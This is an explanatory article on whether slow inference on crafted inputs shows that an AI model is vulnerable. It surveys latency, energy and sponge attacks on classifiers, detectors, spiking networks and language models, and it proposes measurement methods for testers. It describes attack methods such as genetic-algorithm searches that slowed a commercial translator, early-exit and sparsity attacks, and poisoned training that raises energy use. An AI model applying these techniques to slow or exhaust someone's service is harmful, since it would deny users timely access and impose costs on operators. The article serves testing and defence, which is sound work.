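# Inference time on adversarial inputs as a sign that an AI model is vulnerable

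## Inference time, crafted inputs and what "vulnerable" means

Inference time, also called latency, is the time a trained AI model, or a system built around one, takes to turn one input into an output, such as a photograph into the label "dog" or a French sentence into an English one. For many models this time depends on the input, and since about 2020 researchers have shown that an attacker can craft inputs that increase it, sometimes by a factor of thirty or more. Some testers now send a model awkward or hostile inputs, time the answers, and treat a marked slowdown as evidence of a security weakness.

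Giskard's *Denial Of Service* documentation describes a probe for testing AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks). The probe sends an agent standard questions and obfuscated variations that require a reasoning step, then compares the latency and the amount of text generated. Giskard treats a significant slowdown on the obfuscated questions as a sign of vulnerability. Such tests rest on the claim that a model is vulnerable if it takes much longer over adversarial inputs than over comparable harmless ones. Whether that is true depends a good deal on when timing starts and stops, and on what "vulnerable" means.

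### From input to output

When a user sends a compressed photograph over the network to an image classifier on a server, the server first preprocesses it by decompressing it, resizing it and rescaling the pixel values. The server then copies the result to a GPU (the graphics chip that does most of the arithmetic), runs the neural network and sends the answer back. Some systems also process the network's raw output before they return it. Many object detectors, for instance, must remove duplicate detections. Requests also wait at several points, either behind other requests or while the server collects a batch to run together. *IA-MoE* (2026), a paper on scheduling neural networks across machines, splits the end-to-end delay into sending the data in, preprocessing, inference and sending the result back. Its simulator adds queueing, which is the main source of delay there under load.

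The neural network can account for only a small part of inference time. *Beyond Inference* (AbouElhamayed, Balle and colleagues, 2024) timed each stage on an otherwise idle server tuned for speed. Preprocessing on the CPU took up to 56% of the latency for a medium photograph (500×375 pixels) and up to 97% for a large one (3564×2880 pixels). Moving that stage to the GPU lowered the shares only to 49% and 88%. The server shrinks every image to 224×224 pixels before the network receives it, so the network did the same work each time. The CPU figures imply that the large photograph took roughly fifteen times as long as the medium one, and the model caused none of that difference.

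Queueing can matter just as much. When AbouElhamayed and colleagues sent many requests at once, waiting accounted for 34–91% of the latency at the load levels that suited the server best. At 4,096 simultaneous requests, the wait reached three seconds. Anyone who times a service from outside measures only the total of these parts, so they can't tell from that alone which one grew.

### Fixed work and work that depends on content

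A tester can time the neural network alone, without the queue or the preprocessing. Many standard networks perform exactly the same operations for every input of a given size. *Serving DNNs like Clockwork* (Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues, 2020) describes a serving system built on this fact. The paper points out that a typical network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and simple functions with no conditional branches, so the content of a picture has no obvious way to lengthen the run. The team ran ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 11 million times on one GPU with random inputs, one input at a time. The 99.99th percentile running time was within 0.03% of the median. When several requests shared the GPU, the slowest responses became about 100 times slower, although the network still performed the same operations.

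Random inputs are not hostile ones, but the reasoning depends more on the fixed list of operations than on the choice of inputs. For a model like this on ordinary hardware, a slow response is much better evidence about the machine, or about other people's requests, than about the input. Exceptions are possible because, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, memory access and caching can change the measured time even when the number of operations stays the same.

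Other models do different amounts of computation for different inputs, often because their designers wanted to save computation on easy cases. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes static models, whose structure and parameters stay fixed at inference, from dynamic ones, which adapt their structure or parameters to the input. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) covers computer vision networks that stop early, choose among several computational paths, or pass only part of the input to later stages. All of these methods reduce the average amount of computation but leave the maximum roughly unchanged. An attacker can exploit that gap by finding inputs that require close to the maximum.

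Four sources of variation come up again and again in this research:

- Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network costs more.
- A network with early exits stops at an intermediate layer once its confidence is high enough, so an input that keeps the confidence low runs through every layer.
- Many object detectors propose a large number of candidate boxes and then remove the overlapping ones, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) that takes longer the more boxes it receives.
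- A language model generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a longer answer takes longer.

Each source has a natural unit, such as layers run, boxes processed or tokens generated. A count of these units, or work count, is a cleaner measurement than seconds because it does not depend on the hardware, but it measures delay less directly. Gu and colleagues caution that extra work does not necessarily cause a proportional delay, since moving data through memory or waiting for a batch may limit the speed instead.

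### Two things a crafted input can do

An adversarial input is crafted to make a model fail. Of the possible failures, researchers have studied wrong answers the longest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack in which researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. It also mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs. NIST reserves the term "adversarial example" for inputs like these, which stay close to an original but change the model's prediction.

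The other failure is excessive use of resources. A latency attack aims to increase the computation, energy or time a model uses, whether or not its answer changes. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. With a common English dictionary of word pieces, a language model splits the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens. Changing one letter, so that the word ends in "phpbia", raises the count to 7. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" is still 16 characters long but becomes 16 tokens. A translation model has to process every token, and unfamiliar fragments can also lengthen its output, which adds further computation.

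Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without access to its internals. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random inputs and breeds new ones from those with the longest response times. One 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Six seconds is strikingly long, but the 6,000-fold increase calls for more caution because the baseline is so small. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, a paper on slowing down image classifiers, put a round trip to a nearby cloud server at about 11 milliseconds, so a 1-millisecond response can hardly include one.

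Both examples differ from the usual way of overloading a website, which is to flood it with requests. Gu and colleagues stress that a latency attack can work through a single well-formed request of ordinary size. The mechanism they describe therefore excludes oversized inputs and inputs that are slow because the task is hard.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) explain in *Energy-Latency Attacks* that attacks on accuracy and attacks on latency both usually search for an input that optimises a mathematical objective, and that an attacker can turn many accuracy attacks into latency attacks by changing the objective. Latency attacks tend to require more detailed knowledge of the particular architecture and hardware. Despite these similarities, the evidence does not strongly support the idea that a model vulnerable to one kind of attack must be vulnerable to the other.

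### Vulnerable to what?

NIST's glossary page *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. One definition, which is more specific and more useful here, describes a flaw or exposure that could lead to "a failure of confidentiality, integrity, or availability". On that definition, calling a model vulnerable makes little sense without saying which of the three is at risk.

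NIST reproduces the US legal definitions of integrity, availability and confidentiality, and its work on machine learning adapts them to models. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and an attack on it makes the model misperform and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and an attack on it stops other users from getting timely service. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may see information, and an attack on it extracts restricted information. NIST prefers the word "privacy" for this last category because researchers use it both for leaks about the model itself, such as its weights, and for leaks of its training data. The misread road sign is a failure of integrity, while the six-second translation is a failure of availability, the category in which NIST puts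 latency attacks. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide from a software security organisation, likewise lists evasion, data extraction and resource exhaustion as separate threats.

Experiments show that an attack can damage a model's accuracy without slowing it down, and the reverse. Hong and colleagues tested an image classifier with early exits, which let it stop computing once it is confident. It scored 89% on a standard set of small photographs. They measured its use of the exits with a score that is close to 1 when most images leave very early and 0 when none do. On ordinary images the score was 0.77. An existing misclassification attack cut accuracy to 10% but raised the exit score to 0.85, because it made the network confident in its wrong answers. Hong and colleagues then designed an attack that kept the network's confidence low at every exit while favouring the right label. Accuracy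 stayed at 81%, but the exit score fell to 0.02, so nearly every image had to go through the whole network. A simpler misclassification attack also slowed the network, lowering the exit score to 0.55. Still, a tester who measured only inference time would have passed the model under the first attack, even though it misclassified nine images in ten, and failed it under the attack designed to slow it.

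An image classifier with fixed computation performs the same number of operations on every image, so crafted inputs can't make it less available by slowing it down. Yet attackers have fooled such classifiers for over a decade.

Inference time can also affect confidentiality. When running time depends on content, an observer can learn something about what is happening inside the model from the time alone, a leak known as a timing side channel. The times have to differ, but none has to be long, so a model that answers correctly and promptly can still leak information.

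Giskard's claim is narrower than the one-sentence version. Its documentation refers to vulnerability to "reasoning-induced resource exhaustion", which is a claim about availability, and slow responses are at least the right sort of evidence for it. A reader who drops the qualifier may wrongly take the same result to mean that the model is easy to fool or generally insecure.

### One input, one model or one system

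A timing result can also describe different things, the smallest being a single input, such as a prompt that took nine seconds on a particular machine. Repeating the measurement makes the figure steadier, but as Gu and colleagues point out, repeated timings of one input show only how noisy the measurement is and are not a sample of attacks. Even the figure for a single input may mislead on a shared server. Gujarati and colleagues describe how one unusually long request holds up everything queued behind it, so a slow request may be a harmless one that arrived just after somebody else's long one.

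Judging a model requires many crafted inputs, each compared with harmless inputs of the same kind on the same hardware and with the same settings. These comparisons can support a statement such as "crafted images of this type roughly double the running time of this detector". Whether the doubling matters depends on the deployed system, which includes the model, its servers, queues and time limits, and its handling of late answers. Gu and colleagues argue that the same increase in a model's running time can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another. The effect depends, among other things, on the slowed stage's share of the total time, how much slack there is before a deadline, and whether a limit cuts the work off.

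Such limits also change what a tester can observe. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, recommends that operators stop processing and return an error once latency or energy use passes a threshold. Clockwork, the serving system of Gujarati and colleagues, cancels a request before running it if the request is bound to miss its deadline. In such systems, a computationally demanding input may lead to an error or a cancelled request instead of a long response time, and a log of successful responses would not show the problem.

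Hong and colleagues describe a case where the slowdown came mostly from how the model was deployed. They imagined an early-exit classifier with its first part on a small device and the rest in the cloud, so that only images the first part could not classify confidently made the 11-millisecond round trip. On the easier of two image sets, 5% of ordinary images were sent to the cloud, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, 96% were sent, and the average rose to about 11 milliseconds. On the harder set, 67% of ordinary images were already sent, with an average delay of 7.4 milliseconds. The attack raised the share to practically all of them and the average to about 11 milliseconds. The attack defeated the first exit almost completely on both sets, yet the delay grew about twentyfold on the easier set and by half on the harder one. Each average is in effect the share of images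 sent multiplied by the round-trip time, so the added delay is travel time and would disappear if the whole model ran in one place.

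## Why slow inference is treated as a weakness, and how to state the test

### Slow inputs in ordinary software

Programmers treated some slow inputs as security flaws well before anyone used slow inputs to attack a neural network. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) pointed out that many common data structures are fast on average but much slower in the worst case, and that an attacker can work out which inputs cause it.

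One of their examples is the hash table, in which a program stores each item in a numbered slot that it calculates from the item, so it can find the item again by looking in one place. If 10,000 items spread evenly over the slots, adding them takes on the order of 10,000 steps. If an attacker picks items that all go in the same slot, the slot turns into a long list, and the program may have to compare each new item with every earlier one. That comes to 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9,999, or about 50 million comparisons.

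Crosby and Wallach tried such attacks on real programs, including Bro, which watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. They sent it packets chosen for the attack, using less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem. After six minutes the server was spending all its processor time on these packets and dropping as much as 71% of the traffic it was meant to inspect. As a remedy they offered "universal" hashing, which picks the slot calculation at random. It ran about as fast as the usual methods and was provably secure against the attack.

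*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, part of a guide to secure programming, adds sorting routines and regular expressions to the list of targets. A regular expression is a search pattern, and a badly written one can take far longer to process than an overloaded hash table. For example, a pattern might mean "one or more groups, each made of one or more letters *a*, and then a *b*". A text of 30 *a*'s with no *b* can't match this pattern, but a simple matching program may try every way of dividing the letters into groups before it stops. There are 2²⁹ ways, about 537 million, and each additional *a* doubles the number. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the types of flaws that cause software vulnerabilities, has an entry for inefficient algorithmic complexity.

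In all these cases the program still computes the right answer, given enough time. The flaw is the gap between typical and worst-case running time, and that an attacker can trigger the worst case with very little data. Gu and colleagues describe latency attacks as the same idea applied to models whose computation depends on the input, and name hash-table and regular-expression attacks as the most closely related.

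The comparison is good up to a point. An analyst can read the code of a hash table and prove how bad the worst case is. Gu and colleagues note that most studies of neural networks search for slow inputs and report what they find, so the true maximum may be higher. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe. The 50 million comparisons are also wasted work, whereas a longer answer from a language model may be exactly what the user needs.

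### Three conclusions from one slow answer

Suppose a tester finds that a model takes five times as long to process crafted inputs as ordinary ones. People draw at least three different conclusions from this kind of result, and each requires assumptions beyond the timing itself.

The simplest conclusion is that the slowness is itself the failure. This is a claim about availability, and it is the one the software tradition supports. It requires that the extra time come from the input and not from a busy machine, and that an attacker be able to deliver such inputs at an acceptable price. The delay must also matter, because answers arrive too late, other users have to wait or somebody receives a large bill. If these conditions hold, the measured slowdown is itself the harm, so the tester doesn't have to infer anything hidden about the model.

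A stronger claim, about integrity, is that slowness is a sign that the model is being misled. This sign is useful only if misleading inputs usually cause extra computation and harmless inputs seldom do. Neither condition holds for models in general. For example, one attack that Hong and colleagues ran made a network both less accurate and faster. The claim is more plausible for models that reason in text before they answer, since a confusing prompt could cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. But a harmless, difficult question could also cause long reasoning, and the evidence on these models is mixed.

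Someone might also conclude that the variation in time leaks information, which is a confidentiality claim. This is true only if the running time depends on something the observer isn't supposed to know and the differences are large enough to detect above the noise. A model that takes exactly ten seconds on every input reveals nothing through its timing. Gu and colleagues distinguish timing leaks from latency attacks because the observer of a leak doesn't need to make the model do extra work.

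### Who states the criterion, and in what words

Published versions of the criterion differ in which of these conclusions they draw. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Model Security*, write that a significantly longer time for some input may mean that the input has set off a more complex computation, "potentially revealing sensitive information". They recommend adding dummy operations until every input takes the same time. This remedy suits their concern with confidentiality, but it would harm availability because every input would take as long as the slowest one. The system would lose the time it saves on easy inputs, a loss that a latency attacker would otherwise have to work to cause.

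Zhang and colleagues also give sample code for measuring inference time, and it shows how easily such a measurement can go wrong. The code builds a single-layer network, runs it once on each of two batches of random inputs, and prints the two times. The network performs the same operations for both batches, so any difference in time almost certainly comes from the computer. The first batch may well look slower because the first run of a program includes set-up work.

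OWASP treats slowness as a matter of availability and cost. Its *AI Testing Guide* lists "Testing for Resource Exhaustion" under infrastructure, and lists the test for evasion attacks, which make a model give wrong answers, under the model itself. The OWASP AI Exchange describes the outcome of resource exhaustion as lost money or a system that is "very slow or unresponsive", so slowness is part of the harm rather than a sign of some other problem.

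OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the risk category that Giskard cites for its probe, focuses more on whether an application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled" inferences. An unlimited number of quick requests would qualify, but a slow answer under a firm limit wouldn't clearly do so. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, likewise covers large numbers of simple queries as well as small numbers of complex ones. A tester who times single inputs can find only the complex ones.

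Giskard comes closest to a test that could be run as written, since its probe compares obfuscated questions with standard ones. But another wording of the same probe leaves out the comparison and tests whether an agent gives "excessively long or slow responses" to an obfuscated question that comes with decoding instructions. The two wordings can give different results, because an agent that takes 40 seconds to answer any question could fail the version without a baseline and pass the version with one. Neither wording gives a number for "significant" or "excessively".

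The comparison is also imperfect because decoding the question is an additional task, so even a well-behaved model should take somewhat longer on the obfuscated version. A tester could time the decoding and the plain question separately, then check whether the obfuscated question takes much longer than the two combined.

Gavrilas and Morogan, in *Latency, Reasoning, and Hallucination* (2026), used response time and answer quality to measure how language models hold up under stress. They ran three openly available models on a workstation for 48 hours each: gpt-oss (20 billion parameters), DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). They chose "tricky" prompts, such as a question about the best way to fix a crack in a rainbow, and planned to send each one 500 times. They then read the answers for hallucinations (made-up content).

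Qwen2.5 was the fastest, mostly taking 15–30 seconds per answer. It didn't hallucinate, though it sometimes switched from English to Chinese mid-answer. DeepSeek-R1 was slow but steady, mostly taking 45–75 seconds, and tended to contradict itself and invent things towards the end of its answers. gpt-oss was the most erratic, taking from under 5 seconds to more than 140, yet Gavrilas and Morogan found no hallucinations in its answers. (Their table gives these times in milliseconds, but their text uses seconds, and Qwen2.5's 11,780 requests in 48 hours average about 15 seconds each.) Hallucinations therefore appeared in the steadier DeepSeek-R1's answers but not in those of gpt-oss, which had the longest delays. This is slight evidence against using slowness as a sign that a model is being misled, though it comes from only three models.

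The study is weaker as a test of availability. The dataset also contained ordinary prompts, but Gavrilas and Morogan timed only the tricky ones, so they had no baseline and couldn't show that the trickiness caused the delays. Before the analysis, they also removed 61 failed requests for gpt-oss and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these failures were timeouts, which a test of availability should count.

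### Measuring the slowdown

A defensible version of the criterion might be that a deployed model has an availability weakness if an attacker can affordably craft inputs of ordinary size that use far more resources than comparable harmless inputs, and if the extra use breaks a deadline, capacity limit or budget that the tester set beforehand. Much of the difficulty is in defining "resources" and "comparable".

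Gu and colleagues express the extra cost as an amplification factor:

amplification factor of *x* = *M*(*x*) ÷ median of *M* over the set *B*(*x*)

*x* is the crafted input, *M* is whatever the tester measures (such as seconds, joules or tokens), and *B*(*x*) is a set of harmless inputs the tester matched to *x* in advance. If three matched inputs take 48, 50 and 61 milliseconds and the crafted one takes 150, the factor is 150 ÷ 50 = 3. Using the median keeps one unusual delay among the harmless runs from distorting the result. If the attacker made *x* by altering a particular harmless input, the tester divides by *M* for that original input instead.

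Besides the hardware and settings, the tester should match the batch size, the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the inputs, but not the quantity the attack is meant to increase, such as output length. Suppose a crafted question makes a model produce 4,000 tokens when it normally answers such questions in 200. The question has a factor of 20 compared with other questions of its kind, but a factor of 1 compared with harmless prompts that also produce 4,000 tokens, such as requests for a short story, so the second comparison would hide the attack.

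Very small baselines, by contrast, inflate the ratio. The Azure translator's 6,000-fold slowdown, for example, started from a single millisecond. If the baseline is zero, as when a detector finds no candidate boxes in the harmless image, the ratio is undefined. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change in that case, and stating the baseline whenever it is small.

Timing the same prompt many times doesn't give a large sample of prompts. Qwen2.5 received 11,780 requests, but Gavrilas and Morogan describe peaks in its latency that lasted about 500 requests, which suggests that their script finished all the repeats of one prompt before starting the next. If so, the requests covered only about 24 prompts, and the slower models got through about 7 and 11. Gavrilas and Morogan had also switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so the repeats mostly measured variation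 in the computer. The three models also received different sets of prompts.

For attacks on single inputs, Gu and colleagues count each matched pair of a crafted input and its original as one observation. Timing 20 such pairs 50 times each therefore gives 20 observations, not 1,000.

A tester can remove some of the noise. The first few runs after a program starts are often slow because the system is still loading code and reserving memory, so the tester should do some warm-up runs and discard their timings. The timer should also wait for the GPU to finish. The main program carries on while the GPU works, so a timer that doesn't wait may record only how long the program took to hand over the work. Alternating crafted and harmless inputs also helps, because if the chip heats up and slows down during the session, the slowdown affects both kinds equally.

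When a server runs several requests in a batch, a request that needs little computation may have to wait for the one that needs the most, so a harmless input can look slow because of another request in its batch. Timing one input at a time avoids this effect, while timing at the batch size used in production comes closer to what users experience. Either is fine as long as the crafted and harmless runs use the same batch size, but it is best to do both.

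The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives similar advice for attacks that smuggle instructions into a prompt. It recommends sending the attacks through the same filters and configuration as in production, and running them several times because the models may behave differently on each run. For AI agents, it recommends checking that the protections work under normal conditions before attacking them, and reporting how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail. This advice also applies to timing tests, but following it measures the deployed system, so testers still need a separate measurement of the model.

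An average can hide the delays an attack causes. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests take 0.1 seconds and the other two take 10 seconds. The mean is about 0.3 seconds, which is not how long any request took. The median and the 95th percentile are both 0.1 seconds, and only the 99th percentile shows the ten-second waits. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting all three percentiles under both normal and hostile load, along with the delays that harmless users experience during an attack. Estimating the 99th percentile reliably requires many timings, because with only 100 it depends on the slowest one or two.

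Tests should report a count of the work done, such as tokens generated, alongside clock times, because the two together can separate explanations that neither can alone. If a crafted prompt increases both the tokens generated and the seconds taken, the prompt probably caused the delay. If the seconds rise but the token count doesn't, the machine or the queue is the likelier cause. If the work rises but the seconds don't, the hardware is handling the extra load for now but may not be able to when the server is busy. Gavrilas and Morogan attribute DeepSeek-R1's delays to its reasoning and not to long answers, but they give no token counts. Counting everything the model generated, including the reasoning, would have checked this directly.

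The word "affordably" also needs to be defined in numbers. A threefold slowdown from a prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window is a different threat from the same slowdown achieved with a week of access to the model's weights. Gu and colleagues suggest separating the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and counting failed attempts too. The victim's cost should include only what the attack adds to the cost of running the service. They add that a high attack cost is less reassuring when safety is at stake, since an attacker may be willing to spend a lot to delay a single action by a vehicle.

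### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

A large amplification factor for one stage may have little effect on the total. Let *T* be the normal time for the whole system to answer, *f* the share of that time spent in the stage under attack, and *A* the factor by which the attack slows the stage. The stage normally takes *fT* and everything else takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Under attack the total becomes

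(1 − *f*)*T* + *A*·*fT* = *T* × [1 + *f*(*A* − 1)]

so the end-to-end slowdown is 1 + *f*(*A* − 1). The derivation assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack leaves the other stages alone. If a stage runs in parallel with a slower one, it can slow down for a while without delaying the answer at all.

Now suppose the answer is useful only if it arrives within a deadline *D*. The system misses the deadline when *T* × [1 + *f*(*A* − 1)] is greater than *D*. Solving for *A* gives

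*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

Suppose a system normally answers in 50 milliseconds, has a deadline of 100 milliseconds and spends a tenth of its time in the stage under attack. The threshold is 1 + (100/50 − 1)/0.1 = 11, so the attacker has to slow the stage more than 11-fold to make the answer late. The stage normally takes 5 milliseconds and the rest of the system takes 45, so the stage can take up to 55 milliseconds, 11 times its usual length, without missing the deadline. Even with a tenfold slowdown of the stage, the system would answer in 95 milliseconds.

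The stage's share of the time makes a large difference. With the same 50-millisecond system and 100-millisecond deadline:

| Share of time in the attacked stage | Slowdown of the stage needed to miss the deadline | Total time if the stage slows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11-fold | 95 ms |
| 25% | more than 5-fold | 163 ms |
| 50% | more than 3-fold | 275 ms |
| 90% | more than 2.1-fold | 455 ms |

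For the large photograph that AbouElhamayed and colleagues timed, the neural network took as little as 3% of the total time. At that share, an attacker who made the network ten times slower would increase the total by only 27%. But in a chatbot that spends nearly all its time generating text, the user's wait grows by almost the same factor as the model's running time.

The formula treats the normal time as a single number, but real systems' times vary, and they may occasionally miss deadlines without an attack. A fuller test would compare how often the system is late on harmless inputs with how often it is late on crafted ones. Gu and colleagues prefer the difference between the two rates to their ratio. A rise from 0.01% to 1% of frames is a hundredfold increase but adds only about one late frame per hundred, and if the system is never late in normal use, the ratio is undefined. They also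 recommend reporting how late the answers are and how many in a row are late. For a vehicle that can coast through one missing frame, ten missing frames in a row are much more serious than ten scattered over an hour.

Some attacks on availability involve no deadline. If a company pays for every token and nobody is waiting for the answer, the relevant limit is the company's budget. The tester should then multiply the added cost per request by the number of requests an attacker could send.

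### Limits, queues and late answers

Existing limits can make an attack harmless. Suppose the 50-millisecond system has a work cap that keeps the attacked stage from taking more than eight times its usual 5 milliseconds. The worst total is then 85 milliseconds, so no input can make an isolated request miss the deadline by slowing that stage. However, a harmless input may also reach the cap. In an object detector, the cap might then discard real objects, which would reduce accuracy.

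The limit has to be in the right place. Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work entering a computationally heavy stage from caps on the results leaving it. If a detector compares 20,000 candidate boxes and then returns only the best 100 objects, the limit of 100 shortens the output, but the detector still makes every comparison. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange adds that the surrounding platform, not the agent itself, should enforce the limits, and warns that an attacker can still do harm while staying within them.

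The limit also has to be low enough. An advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database concerns fulgur, a software library that renders HTML documents. An enormous height setting in a document could make fulgur produce up to 10,000 pages before a cap stopped it. Versions before that had no cap. The advisory treats even the capped behaviour as a vulnerability and tells users to upgrade.

Queues, by contrast, can turn a tolerable slowdown into a failure. Suppose the same system processes video from a camera that sends a frame every 60 milliseconds. The system finishes each frame before starting the next. If an attack slows the stage fourfold, each frame takes 65 milliseconds. A single frame would meet the 100-millisecond deadline, but each new frame waits 5 milliseconds longer than the one before it, so the ninth attacked frame finishes 105 milliseconds after it arrives and misses the deadline.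 If the attack continues and the system never drops a frame, any slowdown of the stage beyond threefold will eventually cause missed deadlines, although the formula for a single frame gave an elevenfold threshold.

The delay also continues after the attack ends. Once normal frames return, the system processes each one in 50 milliseconds, which reduces the backlog by only 10 milliseconds per frame. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the size of the backlog when an attack ends and the time the system needs to recover. A tester who waits for each answer before sending the next crafted input would not see this backlog.

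The harm from a missed deadline depends on the fallback, which is what the system does when an answer is late. A vehicle that stops safely loses time, but one that continues with the previous frame's detections is acting on old information, so the late answer has much the same effect as a wrong one. A web service that automatically retries timed-out requests may run the same slow input several times, which multiplies the attack's effect without further effort from the attacker.

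People who publish a model for others to deploy don't know any of these details. Developers of software libraries have the same problem, because they never see the programs their libraries run in. In the GCVE entry for the fulgur advisory, the rating for how an attacker could reach the flaw is based on a reasonable worst case, in which the library receives documents from the network, although fulgur itself never connects to one. A model's publisher could do something similar by reporting how much crafted inputs slow each stage, and the share of time and the deadline at which that slowdown would begin to matter. An operator could then substitute the figures for the real system.

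## Classifiers: skipped operations and early exits

### When every image costs the same

An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of arithmetic on every image of a given size, adversarial or not. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that processing a 224×224-pixel photograph takes about 2 billion operations for ResNet-18 and 20 billion for VGG-16, two standard networks.

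*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) mentions a team that ran into this limit while trying to create one reusable pattern that would slow down an object detector on any image. The team first tried to increase the computation in the neural network itself. When that failed, it targeted the processing that comes after the network.

A normal response time on an ordinary GPU does not indicate whether an attacker can fool a model like this. A tester who runs 1,000 adversarial images through ResNet-18 will see no slowdown, even if every image fools the network.

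The cost starts to depend on the image when the chip skips multiplications by zero or the network skips its later layers.

### Chips that skip zeros

Many image networks pass the output of each layer through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a layer computes −2, 0.5, −1 and 3, the next layer receives 0, 0.5, 0 and 3. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a suitable chip can skip half of the multiplications. The share of zeros is called the activation sparsity. If an attacker alters the image so that the first number becomes 0.1 instead of −2, only one zero remains, and the chip must do three-quarters of the multiplications instead of half.

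Ordinary GPU programs generally don't skip scattered zeros, as Gu and colleagues note, so the attack matters mainly for specialised chips. Cinà and colleagues cite early measurements in which an average of 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. A chip designed to skip those operations processed images 1.37 times as fast and used half the energy. These figures suggest that the attack could increase processing time by at most about 37%, because an image that left no zeros would run at the speed of a chip that skips nothing.

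Shumailov and colleagues searched for such images for seven networks. One method used a genetic algorithm, and the other used the network's gradients to increase the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) in every layer at once. They estimated the energy use with a simulator of a zero-skipping chip. The attacks raised it by 1–3% over natural photographs. For ResNet-18, the gradient method increased the estimate from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules, while the genetic algorithm increased it only to 51.8. On MobileNet, a small network for phones, the genetic algorithm's images used slightly less energy than ordinary photographs.

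Attackers had little to gain, because skipping zeros saved only about 13% of ResNet-18's energy on ordinary photographs in the simulator. An attack that prevented all skipping would have added about 15%. All of these figures are for energy. The simulator couldn't give accurate times, and on a real GPU the differences were too small to observe reliably. The same paper's thirtyfold slowdowns come from language models, which work differently.

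The search method may also have been a poor fit. Cinà and colleagues object that the gradient method rewards larger activations rather than more of them. In the example above, raising the 3 to 30 would greatly increase the method's objective without adding any multiplications. Turning −2 into 0.1 would add a quarter of the full work but barely increase the objective.

According to Gu and colleagues, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek found at most about 3% extra energy on the image classifiers they tested for *The SkipSponge Attack* (2025), and could not reproduce the original results. Since 3% is also the top of the original range, the failed reproduction makes little practical difference. An effect this small is hard to tell from the ordinary variation between photographs. Shumailov and colleagues found that some of the 1,000 categories in their image set consistently left fewer zeros than others,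 so an attacker could raise the energy a little by sending ordinary photographs from those categories.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that images of a single uniform colour can also leave fewer zeros. The cause is batch normalisation, a step that many networks apply just before ReLU to rescale and shift each layer's numbers. For example, a filter that responds to edges might produce outputs from −3 to 3 on an ordinary photograph, and a shift of 0.5 still leaves many of them negative. On a blank image the outputs are all close to 0, so the same shift makes nearly all of them positive, and ReLU turns almost none of them into zeros. Müller and Quiring based two quick attacks on this effect, and their images also worked on networks other than the one they were made for.

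So a camera pointed at a white wall, or one with its lens covered, may make such a chip do about as much work as a crafted input would. Gu and colleagues see the finding as a reason to monitor sparsity as a defence, but such a monitor would have to allow for a fair number of harmless blank images.

*Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) proposed the same type of attack in the same year as Shumailov and colleagues. Gu and colleagues report that the attack still worked against two simple countermeasures, setting small activations to zero and storing the input with less precision.

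An attacker who can interfere with training can do much more damage. Cinà and colleagues trained networks to produce few zeros on every input while still classifying correctly. Gu and colleagues found that simulated energy use rose by up to 57%, with accuracy within 3 percentage points of normal. A test that compares crafted inputs with harmless ones would miss this because both take more energy to process, so the amplification factor stays near 1. Only a comparison with a clean copy of the model, or with a figure from before the tampered training, would show the increase.

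### Spiking networks: more work in the same time

Zeros save more work in spiking neural networks, and attacks on those savings have larger effects. Each neuron adds up incoming signals over time and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The chips that run these networks do almost nothing when there is no spike. Each spike triggers one small operation, called a synaptic operation, for every connection it travels along. The number of synaptic operations is therefore a natural measure of work, and energy use is roughly proportional to it.

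Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three spiking networks whose inputs were already streams of on-off events, such as those from a camera that records only changes in brightness. With full knowledge of each network, they adjusted each input separately to produce as many spikes as possible. Synaptic operations rose to 1.5–2.6 times the normal number, and the networks still gave the same answer on at least 98% of inputs. On a network that recognises hand gestures, an input that normally takes about 9 millijoules took about 13 millijoules more. These energy figures are estimates based on a published value of 23.6 picojoules per operation on one Intel chip, and as Gu and colleagues note, they leave out the power the chip draws regardless of its activity.

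Optimising every input separately is slow, and an attacker would have to do it between the sensor and the network. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also computed a single fixed pattern, in about a minute, and applied it to every input. This raised the number of operations by only 9–24% and changed more of the answers than separate optimisation did. Gu and colleagues report that 73–91% of the answers stayed the same.

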